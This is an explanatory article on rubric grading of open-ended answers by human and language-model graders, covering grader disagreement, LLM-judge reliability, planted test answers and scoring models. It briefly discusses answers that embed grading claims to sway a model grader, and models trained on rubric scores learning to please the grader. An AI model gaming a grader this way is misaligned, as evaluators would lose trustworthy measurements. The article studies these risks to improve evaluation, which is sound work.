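The widest disagreement among qualified graders comes from a study of law exams. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, had three Thai bar examiners mark each of the same 15 exam answers out of 10. One answer received 1, 7 and 8.

The examiners had a model answer and an official regulation that bases the score on whether the conclusion is correct and how good the reasoning is. A correct conclusion gets 0 or 1 if the reasoning is unusable and 7 or 8 if it is good. The candidate reached the correct conclusions about a company's liability and discussed good faith, but never cited the section of the law on it that the model answer treats as decisive. The first examiner thought this omission made the reasoning unusable. The other two thought the candidate had explained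 enough of the substance to deserve most of the marks. The regulation has no rule for this situation, so either reading is defensible.

The examiners split the same way on two more answers to that question, scoring them 1, 7 and 7, and 2, 6 and 6.5. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.36 for all 15 answers (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.71) and 0.73 without these three. Removing the most disputed answers is bound to raise agreement, and 15 answers is a very small sample. The pattern is convincing mainly because the first examiner was strict about the same omission each time and close to the others on most of the remaining answers.

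A similar gap in the retry rubric is easy to find. Consider this answer:

"The service is probably overloaded at peak, so I'd cut it to two retries."

The answer gives load as the cause and limits the retries for that reason, so one engineer might give it level 2. Another might calculate that, under the earlier assumptions for the saturated service, two retries still raise traffic by about 50%, compared with 80% for three and 22% for one. That engineer might conclude that the answer doesn't usefully limit retries. It would then get level 0, because it doesn't mention a specific danger of retrying either. The engineers can disagree even after reading the answer carefully because the rubric doesn't specify a maximum number of retries.

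### Severity, halo and central tendency

Some disagreements come more from the grader's habits than from the answer. A severe grader consistently gives lower grades than colleagues do. On the retry question, such a grader might give level 2 only to answers that name the exact resource that is saturated.

When one grader is stricter than another, their disagreements mostly go in one direction. In the table of 100 answers, the first engineer alone gave level 2 to 11 answers, and the second engineer alone gave it to 14. Those numbers are close, so neither is much stricter, and asking one of them to be more generous wouldn't help them agree. If the numbers had been 2 and 23, the first engineer would clearly have had a higher standard for level 2. Messer and colleagues cite a study of about 10,000 candidates in clinical exams, which found that more experienced examiners tended to be more severe.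 Senior engineers might therefore be stricter graders than junior ones.

A grader may be stricter with some answers than with others. One of the four physics instructors gave the lowest score to all three middling answers in round one, but the highest or joint highest score to four of the five best answers. Consistent differences between the instructors accounted for about two-thirds of their disagreement on the middling answers. Evaluators can correct for such differences statistically, but applying a single adjustment across the whole scale would have raised this instructor's top scores even higher.

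Differences in general severity between the HealthBench physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variance in their verdicts. Most disagreements concerned particular replies, so replacing a few harsh graders would have changed little.

The halo effect occurs when a grader's general impression of an answer, or one strong feature of it, affects how they judge the rest. The retry answer with senior framing and a new payment ID is prone to this, because a grader who is impressed by the diagnosis of overload may skim the last sentence or assume that the ID will be handled properly. Separate checks help only if graders look for evidence for each one. If they decide that the answer is senior and then tick all four boxes, the results will match but add no information. Graders are less likely to do this if they apply one check to all the answers before moving to the next.

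Central tendency is the habit of avoiding the ends of the scale. Level 1 is a safe choice for an unsure grader because it can never be wrong by more than one level. If two graders each gave level 1 to 80 of 100 answers and split the rest evenly between levels 0 and 2, they would agree on 66% of answers by chance alone (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.66). That is more than the two engineers in the table agreed on. Grades this concentrated would also do little to separate a strong model from a weak one.

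### Training, double grading and adjudication

Training usually starts with practice answers that have agreed grades and reasons. Graders first grade them alone, then compare their reasons. For the retry question, the practice set should consist mostly of borderline answers, including the one that proposes two retries. The evaluator should measure agreement on new answers that the graders haven't discussed, because otherwise the graders may just remember what the group decided.

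A review of 75 studies by Jönsson and Svingby, which Messer and colleagues summarise, concluded that rubrics can make grading more reliable when they are analytic, specific to the topic, and paired with examples or training. In an engineering design course, tutors' marks varied less after they had graded two benchmark assignments from earlier years. Training can also produce agreement by getting all the graders to adopt one side's view. Akarajaradwong and colleagues chose not to train their Thai examiners together because doing so would have removed the differences in interpretation they wanted to study.

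In double grading, two people grade each answer without seeing each other's grades. In adjudication, a third person settles their disagreements. To settle every disagreement between the two engineers in the table, a third engineer would need to grade 40 answers, bringing the total to 240 gradings. Having three people grade every answer would take 300.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) uses adjudication to assess its human graders. Three senior physicians who hadn't helped write the rubrics independently graded 159 replies. The researchers compared each physician's verdicts with those of the other two. When those two disagreed, a fourth physician decided the reference verdict. This method avoids comparing graders with a reference they helped set and gives a realistic human standard for judging a model grader.

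Adjudication can miss mistakes that both graders make. If two engineers overlook the new payment ID, they will agree on level 2 and nobody will check the grade. Sending the adjudicator a random sample of agreed grades as well can help catch these mistakes.

### What averaging fixes

Averaging several graders' scores reduces the effect of any one grader's mistakes. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts by how much. If a single grader's reliability is r, the average of k graders has a reliability of

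r_k = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With r = 0.5 and three graders, the reliability of the average grade is 1.5/2, or 0.75. Each extra grader helps less than the one before. Five graders would bring reliability to 0.83, and nine would bring it to 0.90. The three middling physics answers had a single-grader ICC of 0.28, which rises to 0.61 for the average of all four instructors. Reports of an ICC should therefore specify whether it is for one grader or for an average.

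The formula assumes that the graders are about equally reliable and that their errors are unrelated. Averaging can't remove a bias that all the graders share, such as a preference for long answers.

It also treats every disagreement as an error, and some are. In round one of the physics study, one instructor gave a solution 20 points on an 18-point rubric. This was presumably a slip in scoring or recording that the instructor would surely correct if someone pointed it out. Averaging reduces the effect of such a mistake, but correcting it is better.

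The Thai examiners' scores of 1, 7 and 8 average 5.3. On the official scale, a correct answer in that range has "acceptable" reasoning, a verdict none of the three gave. The answer that proposes two retries has the same problem. If half the graders give it level 2 and half give it level 0, the average is 1, but nobody thinks it is a good junior answer. With enough graders on each side, that average would be very stable, and a reader who saw only the average would not know that engineers disagreed about the advice. The majority grade would also hide the disagreement.

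Messer and colleagues describe a study in which Henderson and colleagues found a similar disagreement among 30 instructors. The study included two exam solutions that set good reasoning against correctness. Twelve instructors graded one solution higher, thirteen graded the other higher, and five graded them equally. More graders would have made the average grades more precise but couldn't have settled whether reasoning or correctness should count for more.

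To tell an error from a real disagreement, an evaluator can show each grader the other's reason and ask them to reread the answer. A grader who missed the new payment ID will probably change the grade, but an engineer who thinks two retries are too many for an overloaded service probably won't. Graders should record their grades first, because some people give way to a more senior or confident colleague without being persuaded.

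If the disagreement remains, the evaluator has to decide what the rubric should reward. For the two-retry answer, a reasonable rule would be to count a smaller fixed number of retries as a limit only if it is one or zero. This would make grades more consistent, but it wouldn't prove that the engineers who accept two retries are wrong. Where experienced engineers remain evenly split, it is more honest to keep both grades and report a model's results under each reading. For example, if 8 of a model's 50 level 2 grades depend on accepting two retries, the model has 50 senior answers under the reading that accepts them and 42 under the other, and hiring more graders wouldn't narrow that range.

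## How language models grade the levels

If two engineers each grade the same 1,000 answers, they have 2,000 answers to read in total, and each new model tested adds more. Most evaluations therefore use a language model as the grader, and people grade only a sample to check how far the grader's other grades can be trusted.

### From an answer to a grade

The grader's prompt contains the question, the rubric with its gate and notes, the anchor answers with the reasons for their grades, and the answer to be graded. It shouldn't reveal which model wrote the answer. It should also tell the grader to ignore any instructions or claims about grading that the answer contains, such as "This response meets every requirement for level 2."

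If the grader returns only a level, nobody can see where it went wrong. It should instead return a yes or no for each of the four checks in the earlier checklist, with the words that support it. For the answer "No. One retry at most, and find out what's saturated", the grader should return yes for load as a cause (quoting "what's saturated"), yes for limiting the retries ("One retry at most"), no for giving a danger of retrying and a way to reduce it, and yes for avoiding harmful steps. A short program can then confirm that the quoted words appear in the answer and apply the fixed rule, which gives level 2.

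*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) is an open-source program that works in a similar way. It sends a separate request for each check and each grader, so three graders and four checks need twelve requests per answer. Each request returns "met", "unmet" or "cannot assess" with a short reason, and the program combines the graders' verdicts, for example by majority vote. Rao and Callison-Burch warn that the reasons are rationalisations after the fact. They can help a reviewer spot a mistake, but they don't show how the grader reached its verdict.

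Separate requests keep a good result on one check from influencing the next, but they give the grader no information about how the checks relate. Rao and Callison-Burch tested the program on students' answers to college chemistry questions, which teaching assistants had marked against 27 yes/no criteria. Gemini 3 Flash matched the assistants on about 81% of verdicts. Its two worst criteria were for partial explanations. On one, it matched the assistants on only 5 of 32 answers, because it tended to give credit where they hadn't. Perhaps the assistants gave the partial mark only to students who had missed the full one, which a grader given a single criterion can't take into account. Level 1 of the retry rubric has the same structure, since it begins "The answer doesn't reach level 2, but". It is safer to ask the grader for the checks and have the program work out the level.

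### What agreement with people can show

The evaluator compares the model's grades with the engineers' grades on the sample, using the same statistics as for two human graders. Disagreement between the engineers limits how closely the model can match them both. In the earlier table of 100 answers, the two engineers agreed on 60. On the other 40, a model grader can match at most one of them, so its average agreement with the two can't exceed 80%.

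That limit is higher than the 60% agreement between the engineers themselves. *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (Alonso-Carracedo, Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues, 2026) treats agreement between human graders as the ceiling for models. Three instructors and four models graded 1,200 exam answers in which students wrote short Linux commands. The instructors' ICC was 0.949, and the best model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, reached 0.888 against their consensus.

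But when two instructors are compared, both make mistakes, whereas a perfect grader would make none. If the mistakes are random, a perfect grader's correlation with one instructor would be √r, where r is the instructor's reliability. That is 0.974 here, and the correlation with the average of all three instructors would be about 0.99. The model was therefore further from perfect than the comparison with 0.949 suggests.

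The limit matters more when the human grades are less reliable. The two engineers' ICC was 0.56, so a perfect grader would correlate at only about √0.56, or 0.75, with one of them. A model that reaches 0.70 could be almost perfect, or it could be giving long answers higher grades, as that engineer does, which raises the correlation without improving the grades.

A matching average is much weaker evidence of agreement than a high correlation. In the Linux exam, GPT-5.2 with the rubric gave students an average of 5.40 out of 10, almost exactly the instructors' 5.41. But it gave full marks to 381 answers and zero to 213, while the average instructor gave full marks to 557 and zero to 350. It was stricter than the instructors at the top of the scale and more lenient at the bottom, and these differences cancelled out in the average.

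A model grader can assign each level as often as engineers do and still misgrade individual answers. Suppose engineers grade 100 retry answers, placing 30 at level 0, 40 at level 1 and 30 at level 2. The model raises ten jargon-filled answers from level 1 to level 2 and lowers ten terse ones from level 2 to level 1. The average grade and the number of answers at each level stay the same, but a third of the model's level 2 grades are wrong.

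### How much the rubric helps

Competition mathematics gives a good idea of how much model graders depend on a rubric. For *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025), experts scored 435 proofs written by language models from 0 to 7. They used a marking scheme for each problem that listed what earned and lost points. The researchers then had models grade the same proofs with different supporting documents. These are the results for o3, an OpenAI model from 2025:

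| Provided with the problem and proof | Average error (points) | Within one point of the experts | Average over-scoring (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 1.68 | 49.5% | 0.92 |
| Reference solution | 1.33 | 65.3% | 0.48 |
| Marking scheme | 1.07 | 72.8% | −0.38 |
| Both | 0.96 | 76.5% | −0.01 |

Without either document, o3 over-scored weak proofs (those worth 0 to 2 points) by 1.7 points on average. It also scored strong proofs about 0.8 points lower than it did with both documents. A grader with no rubric for the retry question might similarly score the weakest and strongest answers too close to level 1.

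Some of the improvement probably comes from the model learning the experts' conventions rather than understanding the proofs better. When Ma and colleagues replaced the experts' marking schemes with newly generated ones, o3's agreement with the experts fell, although a language model had written the original schemes too. A model grader for the retry question therefore needs the exact rubric the engineers used, including late additions such as the rule about two retries.

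Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, controlled the errors more closely. They took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and planted mistakes meant to lose a chosen number of points, producing 48 flawed solutions. Two experts graded these and agreed with each other at a weighted kappa of 0.76. The models' agreement with the experts stayed below 0.70 when they had a reference solution and marking scheme, and the best model reached 0.53 without them. Some smaller models, including GPT-5-mini, agreed less with the experts when they had these documents, and often couldn't follow the reference solution.

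On the Linux exam, adding the rubric raised the ICC of all four models by 0.05 to 0.07. With the rubric, the best and worst models were 0.04 apart, so for those short answers the rubric affected the ICC more than the choice of model did.

### Harder questions and better answers

Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues divided their questions into four levels, from displaying information to managing running processes, and concluded that agreement falls as questions become more demanding. But in their results with the rubric, only GPT-5.2 had its lowest agreement on the most demanding questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM 5 had theirs on the second level, which covers tasks like copying files, and Gemini's ICC stayed between 0.88 and 0.89 at all four levels. These results give only weak support for having a model grade the easy questions and people grade the hard ones.

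There is better evidence that good answers are harder to grade than poor ones. Rao and Callison-Burch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash grade reports by three AI research tools on 931 yes/no criteria. The two graders agreed in 78.5% of the 2,793 pairs of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.53. Kappa was 0.65 for the lowest-scoring tool and 0.40 for the highest-scoring one. The graders disagreed 27.9% of the time on criteria that called for critical analysis, compared with 21.5% overall.

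In three-quarters of the disagreements, Gemini had marked the criterion as met and Claude hadn't. Much of the difference may therefore come from Claude grading more strictly, and without human grades nobody can tell which grader was more accurate. But testing a grader only on weak models' answers could overstate its reliability, because a better model will produce more answers near the upper boundary, where the grader may be less reliable.

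Models can also overestimate how much expertise a question requires. For *QuantumBench* (Minami, Ishigaki and colleagues, 2025), three researchers rated the expertise needed to understand quantum science questions on a four-level scale. GPT-5, using the same descriptions of the levels, tended to rate the questions higher. Minami and colleagues suggest that long problem descriptions full of equations may have contributed. They didn't test this, and rating a question differs from grading an answer. Still, a grader that mistakes technical wording for expertise would make errors at the boundary between the middle and senior levels.

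### Credit for vocabulary

The retry rubric is especially vulnerable to this because language models easily write long, fluent answers full of terms that senior engineers use. A grader that treats mentioning an idea as using it would give level 2 to the earlier answer that lists senior concepts and then approves all three retries.

Ma and colleagues saw a similar mistake when they inspected 50 proofs that their best grader had repeatedly misjudged. The over-scored proofs typically followed the structure of the marking scheme or used sophisticated methods, but their central claims were false. The grader also tended to treat fatal errors as small gaps in the explanation. A grader could make both mistakes on the retry answer that has senior framing and a new payment ID.

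A rubric can also reward polish when people do the grading. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026), three university students of Korean language and literature scored 24 essays by language models and six by school students on a 100-point rubric. The models' essays averaged 71.8 points and the school students' essays 53.4. Spelling and suitably formal language accounted for 44.7% of that gap. The models' essays got full marks for spelling from every grader, and for formality in 70 of 72 ratings. The school students had the highest or joint highest average on creativity and natural phrasing, although the graders agreed poorly on those criteria.

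Thirty essays are too few to say much about models and school students in general. But the study shows that when a rubric gives points for things language models nearly always do well, the total score may reveal little about the qualities that are harder to judge. A criterion such as "uses correct technical terms" would have this effect in the retry rubric.

The evidence on length is less direct. Rao and Callison-Burch also tested Gemini 3 Flash on 100 invented chatbot conversations. It correctly identified 70% of the replies labelled too short but only 14% of those labelled too long. A language model had written the labels, so they aren't a firm standard. The result suggests that the grader rarely detects excess length, but not that it gives longer answers higher grades. Failing to detect excess length could still help long answers, because they have more chances to include a phrase that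 satisfies one of the checks.

### Models trained against a rubric

These weaknesses matter more if developers use rubric scores to train a model, since the model may learn whatever the grader rewards. Rao and Callison-Burch trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to follow complex instructions, using Gemini 3 Flash's scores as the reward. On 81 prompts not used for training, its average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 at the best of ten checkpoints. When GPT-5.4-mini graded new answers from the original and trained models, the gain shrank from 0.039 to 0.023 and was no longer statistically significant.

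The smaller gain could mean that the model had partly learned to write answers that Gemini in particular scores highly. It could also be chance, because both the answers and the grader had changed, and picking the best checkpoint probably inflated the original gain. The answers became a third shorter on average, so the model hadn't learned to pad them. They improved most in style, phrasing and format, but still failed some criteria about content and facts.

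Rewriting a model's instructions to suit a rubric can have a similar effect. In another experiment, Rao and Callison-Burch had Llama 3.1 8B review ten scientific papers. A second model rewrote its one-line instructions using feedback from the rubric grader, which raised the reviews' score from 0.47 to 0.85. Instructions written by experts scored 0.82. With GPT-5.4-mini as the grader, the rewritten instructions still raised the score, from 0.58 to 0.74, but the experts' instructions scored 0.78. The differences between the rewritten and expert instructions could be due to chance, but a developer who had used only the first grader might have concluded that the automatic rewrite was better.

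Someone who trains a model on the retry rubric should therefore test it on different questions with a different model grader, and have engineers grade some of the answers. Otherwise, an increase in level 2 grades might only mean that the model has learned to use the word "saturated".

### Repeated runs and different developers

Grading each answer several times reduces random errors, but the benefit is often small. When Ma and colleagues took the median of five runs of o3, the average error fell from 0.98 to 0.93 points. On the olympiad solutions, a majority vote over 16 runs gave Gemini 3 Pro a weighted kappa of 0.45, the same as a single run. Those runs used a setting that makes a model's output vary little, so they mostly repeated the same mistakes.

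Ospanov and colleagues made the repetition more effective by having the model argue for each possible score and then rate how fair each argument was, which raised Gemini 3 Pro's weighted kappa to 0.63. The method would take little compute to try on a three-level rubric, which needs only three arguments per answer. However, the evidence for it comes from just 48 solutions.

Using graders from different developers guards against a model favouring answers from its own family. Gemini 2.5 Pro over-scored its own proofs by 1.4 points on average but didn't over-score o3's. Self-preference may explain only part of this, because o3 and DeepSeek-R1 also over-scored the Gemini proofs, by 0.3 and 1.0 points.

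Graders from different developers can make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek with two cheaper classifiers, which choose a grade without writing any reasoning. On all seven sets of material with ordered levels, the graders agreed more with one another than with people. For one set of chatbot replies, the average weighted kappa was 0.66 among the graders and 0.31 between the graders and people. When one of the classifiers was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if the errors had been unrelated.

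Some of these shared errors may be differences in convention, because the human raters used other instructions. But the shared errors undermine the Spearman–Brown formula's assumption that graders' errors are unrelated, so three model graders that agree on level 2 may provide little more evidence than one.

Language models can agree with each other on grades and still disagree with people. In *EnterpriseClawBench* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which grades AI agents on office tasks from a real company, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked slides, spreadsheets and other visual work in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.87. Claude's correlation with human scores, however, was −0.26 on 24 visual items, compared with 0.79 on 24 text items. The samples are small, but an evaluator whose engineering questions ask for diagrams should check the grades on those answers separately.

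### Testing a grader with planted answers

Before using a model grader, an evaluator can test it on answers whose levels are already known. The method of Ospanov and colleagues is easy to adapt to the retry question: the evaluator starts with the typical level 2 answer and changes one thing at a time. Approving all three retries and deleting the cap on them makes it level 1. Giving the retry a new payment ID makes it level 0.

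Other planted answers can test whether vocabulary affects the grade. For example, the evaluator could add this sentence to the typical level 1 answer: "Saturation, retry budgets and cascading failures are also important considerations." The grade shouldn't change. An answer that expresses a senior idea in plain words should get level 2: "The service can't keep up at the busiest time, and trying again gives it more work. Try once more, then give up."

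Engineers who don't know the intended levels should grade the planted answers too. The two olympiad experts gave exactly the same score to only 58% of the solutions, even though each solution had a target score. An answer the engineers disagree about is more useful for improving the rubric than for testing the grader. None of the planted answers should appear in the grader's prompt as anchors.

A reasonable test might have 20 answers at each level, mostly near the boundaries between levels. Two models from different developers would each grade every answer five times to show which grades are unstable. In the real evaluation, engineers can review the answers on which the models disagree or a model's grades vary between repeats, along with a random sample of those on which the models agree.

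The evaluator should report the errors at each boundary separately and in both directions. If a grader wrongly marks 4 of the 40 planted level 0 and level 1 answers as level 2, its measured error rate is 10%, but with so few answers the true rate could plausibly be between about 4% and 23%. Suppose the true rate is 10% and the grader correctly recognises 90% of level 2 answers. If only 10 of a model's 100 answers deserve level 2, the grader will find about 9 of them and wrongly mark about 9 others as level 2. About half of the reported level 2 grades would then be wrong, even though the grader placed 90% of the answers on the correct side of the upper boundary.

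## Turning levels into numbers

People who compare language models usually want one number for each model, not a list of levels. The usual method is to count level 0 as 0, level 1 as 0.5 and level 2 as 1, then average the scores over all questions. An evaluator can also weight the questions, for example by counting the retry question twice because payment failures are expensive.

The choice of 0.5 matters because it determines how much partial credit a junior answer gets, whereas setting the ends of the scale at 0 and 1 only fixes the unit.

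### What level 1 is worth

Suppose two models each answer the same 20 questions. These results are invented:

| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Total if level 1 is worth 0.5 | Total if level 1 is worth 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 16 | 2 | 10 | 6.8 |
| Model B | 8 | 5 | 7 | 9.5 | 8.5 |

If level 1 is worth w, model A scores 2 + 16w and model B scores 7 + 5w, so they tie when w is 5/11, or about 0.45. Model A wins under the usual rule, which sets w just above that point at 0.5, and loses if w is 0.3. Model B would also win at 0.4, and few people who use the usual rule could explain why level 1 should be worth 0.5 instead.

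One way to choose w is to estimate what an answer at each level is worth to the people who use it. Suppose a level 2 answer saves a team 60 minutes, a level 1 answer saves 20 because a senior engineer has to check it, and a level 0 answer saves nothing. Level 1 is then worth 20/60, or 0.33, and B is the better model. But if people sometimes act on level 0 answers, so that each one wastes 30 minutes on average, the step from level 0 to level 1 is worth 50 of the 90 minutes between the ends of the scale, so w is 0.56 and A is better. Level 1 answers save the same 20 minutes in both cases, but w is higher in the second because level 0 answers do harm.

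Imagining a bet can also help in choosing w. A team that sets w at 0.5 has no preference between a certain level 1 answer and a coin toss between level 0 and level 2. For advice on a live payment service, many teams would probably take the certain level 1 answer, so their w should be above 0.5. An engineer who is collecting ideas and can easily discard bad ones might prefer the coin toss.

### Adding points or using a gate

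Adding up points lets strengths make up for weaknesses. On the four-item checklist for the retry question, the answer with senior framing and a new payment ID got three points out of four, although it could charge customers twice. A gate prevents strengths from making up for the most serious errors.

An evaluator could try to fix this by giving more weight to the item about harmful steps. That item has to be worth three points for the harmful answer to score no higher than the typical level 0 answer. The typical level 2 answer then gets six points, the terse answer five, the typical level 1 answer four, and the harmful and level 0 answers three each. The order is now right, but the level 0 answer gets half the available points for approving the colleague's plan. Adding another item to the checklist may also mean raising the weight again.

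A gate is simpler. It multiplies the points by 1 if the answer passes and by 0 if it fails, so it works with any number of other items.

Even with a gate on each answer, a model's good answers can still make up for its dangerous ones in the average. A model with 18 level 2 answers and two that fail the gate still averages 0.9. The evaluator should therefore report the number of gate failures next to the average. A team might also reject any model that fails the gate once, but 20 questions are too few to make this a strong safeguard. A model that fails the gate on 10% of questions has about a 12% chance of passing all 20.

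### Reporting both boundaries

An evaluator can avoid choosing w by reporting the share of answers at or above each boundary:

| | At least level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 10% |
| Model B | 60% | 35% |

Model A is more dependable, while model B gives more senior answers but also more inadequate ones. A team that uses answers without checking them might choose A, and a team with a senior engineer to review every answer might choose B.

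The average is a mixture of the two shares:

average = w × (share at level 1 or above) + (1 − w) × (share at level 2).

A model that leads on both shares therefore has the higher average for any w between 0 and 1. The value of level 1 affects the ranking only when each model leads on one share, as is the case here.

The shares can also show a difference that is not visible in the average. If the 20 questions are a random sample, the standard error of the difference between the two totals is about 2.2 points. A's lead of 0.5 and B's lead of 1.7 are both smaller than that, so the totals are little evidence that either model is better. But the gaps of 30 and 25 percentage points in the shares are each about two standard errors, so the models probably do behave differently.

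If a leaderboard needs one number, its publisher can report the average along with the tie point, for example "A is ahead if a level 1 answer is worth more than 0.45 of a level 2 answer." This is easy with three levels because only one value can vary, compared with three values on a five-level scale.

### The argument over averages

The objection to averaging levels goes back to *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), in which the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales. On an ordinal scale, any numbers that keep the order are equally good. An interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, also has equal steps, and a ratio scale, such as length, has a true zero as well. An average makes sense only if the steps have a known size. Stevens's objection applies here because changing the value of level 1 from 0.5 to 0.3 keeps the order of the levels but reverses the ranking of models A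 and B. He still accepted that averaging ordinal data often gave useful results.

Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, argue that treating ordinal ratings as ordinary numbers is riskier than most researchers assume. They show that it can create false differences, hide real ones, and even reverse the order of two groups. Averaging several ratings doesn't solve the problem. They also checked articles in three psychology journals that mentioned Likert scales, which run from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Every article that analysed ordinal data treated the ratings as ordinary numbers.

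They recommend an ordered-probit model instead. It assumes that each answer has a quality on a continuous scale, that these qualities follow a normal distribution, and that two cut points divide the scale into the three levels. Fitting the model gives estimates of the average quality and how much quality varies among answers.

An invented example shows how such a reversal can happen. Out of 100 answers each, model C has 1 at level 0, 26 at level 1 and 73 at level 2, while model D has 16, 15 and 69. C has more answers above each boundary, so its average is higher for any w. But D has the higher average quality under an ordered-probit model in which the spread of quality can differ between C and D. D's average is 2.0 and C's is 1.4, measured from the lower cut point in units of the distance between the cut points. Because few of D's answers are at level 1, the estimated spread of their quality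 is wide, which puts many of its level 2 answers far above the upper cut point.

No grader has checked whether those answers are that good, because level 2 is the highest grade, so the estimate depends on the assumed normal distribution. C is the better choice for a team that cares only about which level an answer reaches, and the reversal is not a reason to distrust the average. The reversal would matter to someone who wanted to know how good the answers were beyond the upper boundary, but a finer rubric would be a safer way to find out.

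Ordinal methods have a stronger case when the aim is to detect small differences. Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, simulated experiments in which people rated the output of two language systems, with settings based on several real sets of ratings. An ordinal method with 50 texts per system was about as likely to detect a real difference as an ordinary linear method with 100. This comparison favours the ordinal method somewhat, because the simulation generated ratings the way that method assumes. Howcroft and Rieser also accept that a much simpler test, such as comparing the systems' shares of positive ratings, can be enough when the systems differ a lot.

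Three levels are too few for the usual defence of averages, which is that they lose little when a scale has enough levels. Jones (2021) notes the rule of thumb that ordinary linear methods often work well with five or more levels, before turning to the newer criticism. Ordinal methods have also become easier to use, since Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) provide a tutorial and free software for them.

But an average of levels can measure time saved rather than quality. If 0, 0.33 and 1 stand for 0, 20 and 60 minutes saved, Stevens's objection doesn't apply, because time has equal steps. The estimates of the minutes may be poor, but a team can check them by timing its engineers, which it can't do for the claim that a junior answer is half as good as a senior one.

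### The partial credit model

Averages also treat all questions alike, so a language model given harder questions is at a disadvantage. Item response models, which are common in educational testing, correct for this by estimating the difficulty of each question. The simplest, developed by Georg Rasch, is for answers marked right or wrong. It assumes that the odds of a right answer depend only on the difference between the test taker's ability and the question's difficulty.

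Masters (1982), in *A Rasch Model for Partial Credit Scoring*, extended it to answers with several ordered levels. Each question has a separate difficulty for each boundary, and these can differ from one question to the next. If θ is the ability and δₖ is the difficulty of the boundary between levels k − 1 and k, then

ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δₖ.

Here Pₖ is the probability of an answer at level k, and ln is the natural logarithm. With three levels, the probabilities are therefore in the proportions

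P₀ : P₁ : P₂ = 1 : e^(θ − δ₁) : e^(2θ − δ₁ − δ₂).

Suppose the retry question has a lower boundary of −1 and an upper boundary of 1.5. For a model with an ability of 0, the proportions are 1 : 2.72 : 0.61. Dividing each by their sum, 4.33, gives probabilities of 0.23, 0.63 and 0.14. The table shows how they change with ability.

| Ability | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
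| 0 | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.37 | 0.61 |

When ability equals a boundary's difficulty, the levels on either side of that boundary are equally likely. Level 1 is therefore the most likely result for abilities between −1 and 1.5, the difficulties of its two boundaries.

The method is useful when models have answered different questions from a large bank. Unlike an average of levels, it can also show which boundary between levels is hard to cross on a given question. The retry question, for example, might have an easy lower boundary, because so much published advice recommends payment IDs, and a difficult upper one.

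However, the partial credit model doesn't avoid the choice of w. Its formula counts the levels in equal steps, as 0, 1 and 2. If all the language models answer the same questions, it ranks them by the sum of their levels, which is the same as setting w at 0.5. Model A's sum is 20 and model B's is 19, so A is slightly ahead.

The results for A and B also fit the formula badly. It predicts that two models with almost the same ability will have almost the same mix of levels on the same questions, but A has 16 level 1 answers and B has 5. By a rough chi-squared test, chance would produce mixes this different only about once in 400 comparisons. An evaluator should then report the two boundaries separately, because a single ability number describes neither model well.

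Estimating the difficulties also takes a lot of data. Twenty questions have 40 boundaries, and five language models would provide only 100 grades for estimating the 40 difficulties and five abilities. An average is cruder but doesn't require these estimates.

### When the boundaries come out reversed

The formula allows the upper boundary to have a lower difficulty than the lower boundary. If a question's estimates are 1 for the lower boundary and −1 for the upper one, the probabilities of the three levels at an ability of 0 are 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42. Level 1 is never the most likely result for this question, because the ability would have to be both above 1 and below −1. Researchers call these reversed or disordered thresholds, and they have argued for decades about what they mean.

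David Andrich, whose earlier rating scale model Masters extended, treats boundaries that are out of order as a sign that the levels don't work. Andrich (1996), in *Category Ordering and their Utility*, gives the example of a five-level scale with boundary estimates of 0.2, −0.9, 0.9 and −0.2. These are out of order even though people in higher categories had higher measures on average, which made the scale seem ordered. Andrich argues that if people can't really distinguish two neighbouring categories, the estimate for the boundary between them tends to be too low. Combining the second category with the third, and the fourth with the fifth, left three categories with boundaries in the right order.

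Adams, Wu and Wilson (2012) disagree in *The Rasch Rating Model and the Disordered Threshold Controversy*. They show that if the data fit the model, the levels are in order even if the boundary estimates are not. Reversed estimates reflect how many answers fall into each level and are not necessarily a problem. Andrich has replied that the data should be able to contradict the order of the levels, so the model should not guarantee it.

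A calculation in Winsteps' *Disordered Rasch-Andrich thresholds*, a manual page for software that fits these models, supports Adams and colleagues on the mathematics. In the example, 1,000 people have exactly the ability at which half of them should reach at least the middle of three levels. If the middle level is narrow, 500 might get the lowest grade, 10 the middle one and 490 the highest. The estimates are then about ln(500/10) = 3.9 for the lower boundary and ln(10/490) = −3.9 for the upper one. The boundaries are strongly reversed even though the data fit the model perfectly.

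On the retry question, a narrow level 1 could have two different causes. Perhaps engineers who know enough to protect customers from double charges nearly always recognise the overload too. Level 1 answers would then be rare, but easy for graders to identify and still better than level 0 answers. Or perhaps graders can't tell what belongs at level 1 and put most doubtful answers in the level above or below. The boundary estimates could look the same in both cases.

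An evaluator who finds reversed estimates should therefore inspect the rubric before deciding whether to change it. The evaluator should check how well graders agree on the level 1 answers and whether engineers prefer those answers to level 0 ones in direct comparisons. If graders agree well and engineers prefer the level 1 answers, the level can stay.

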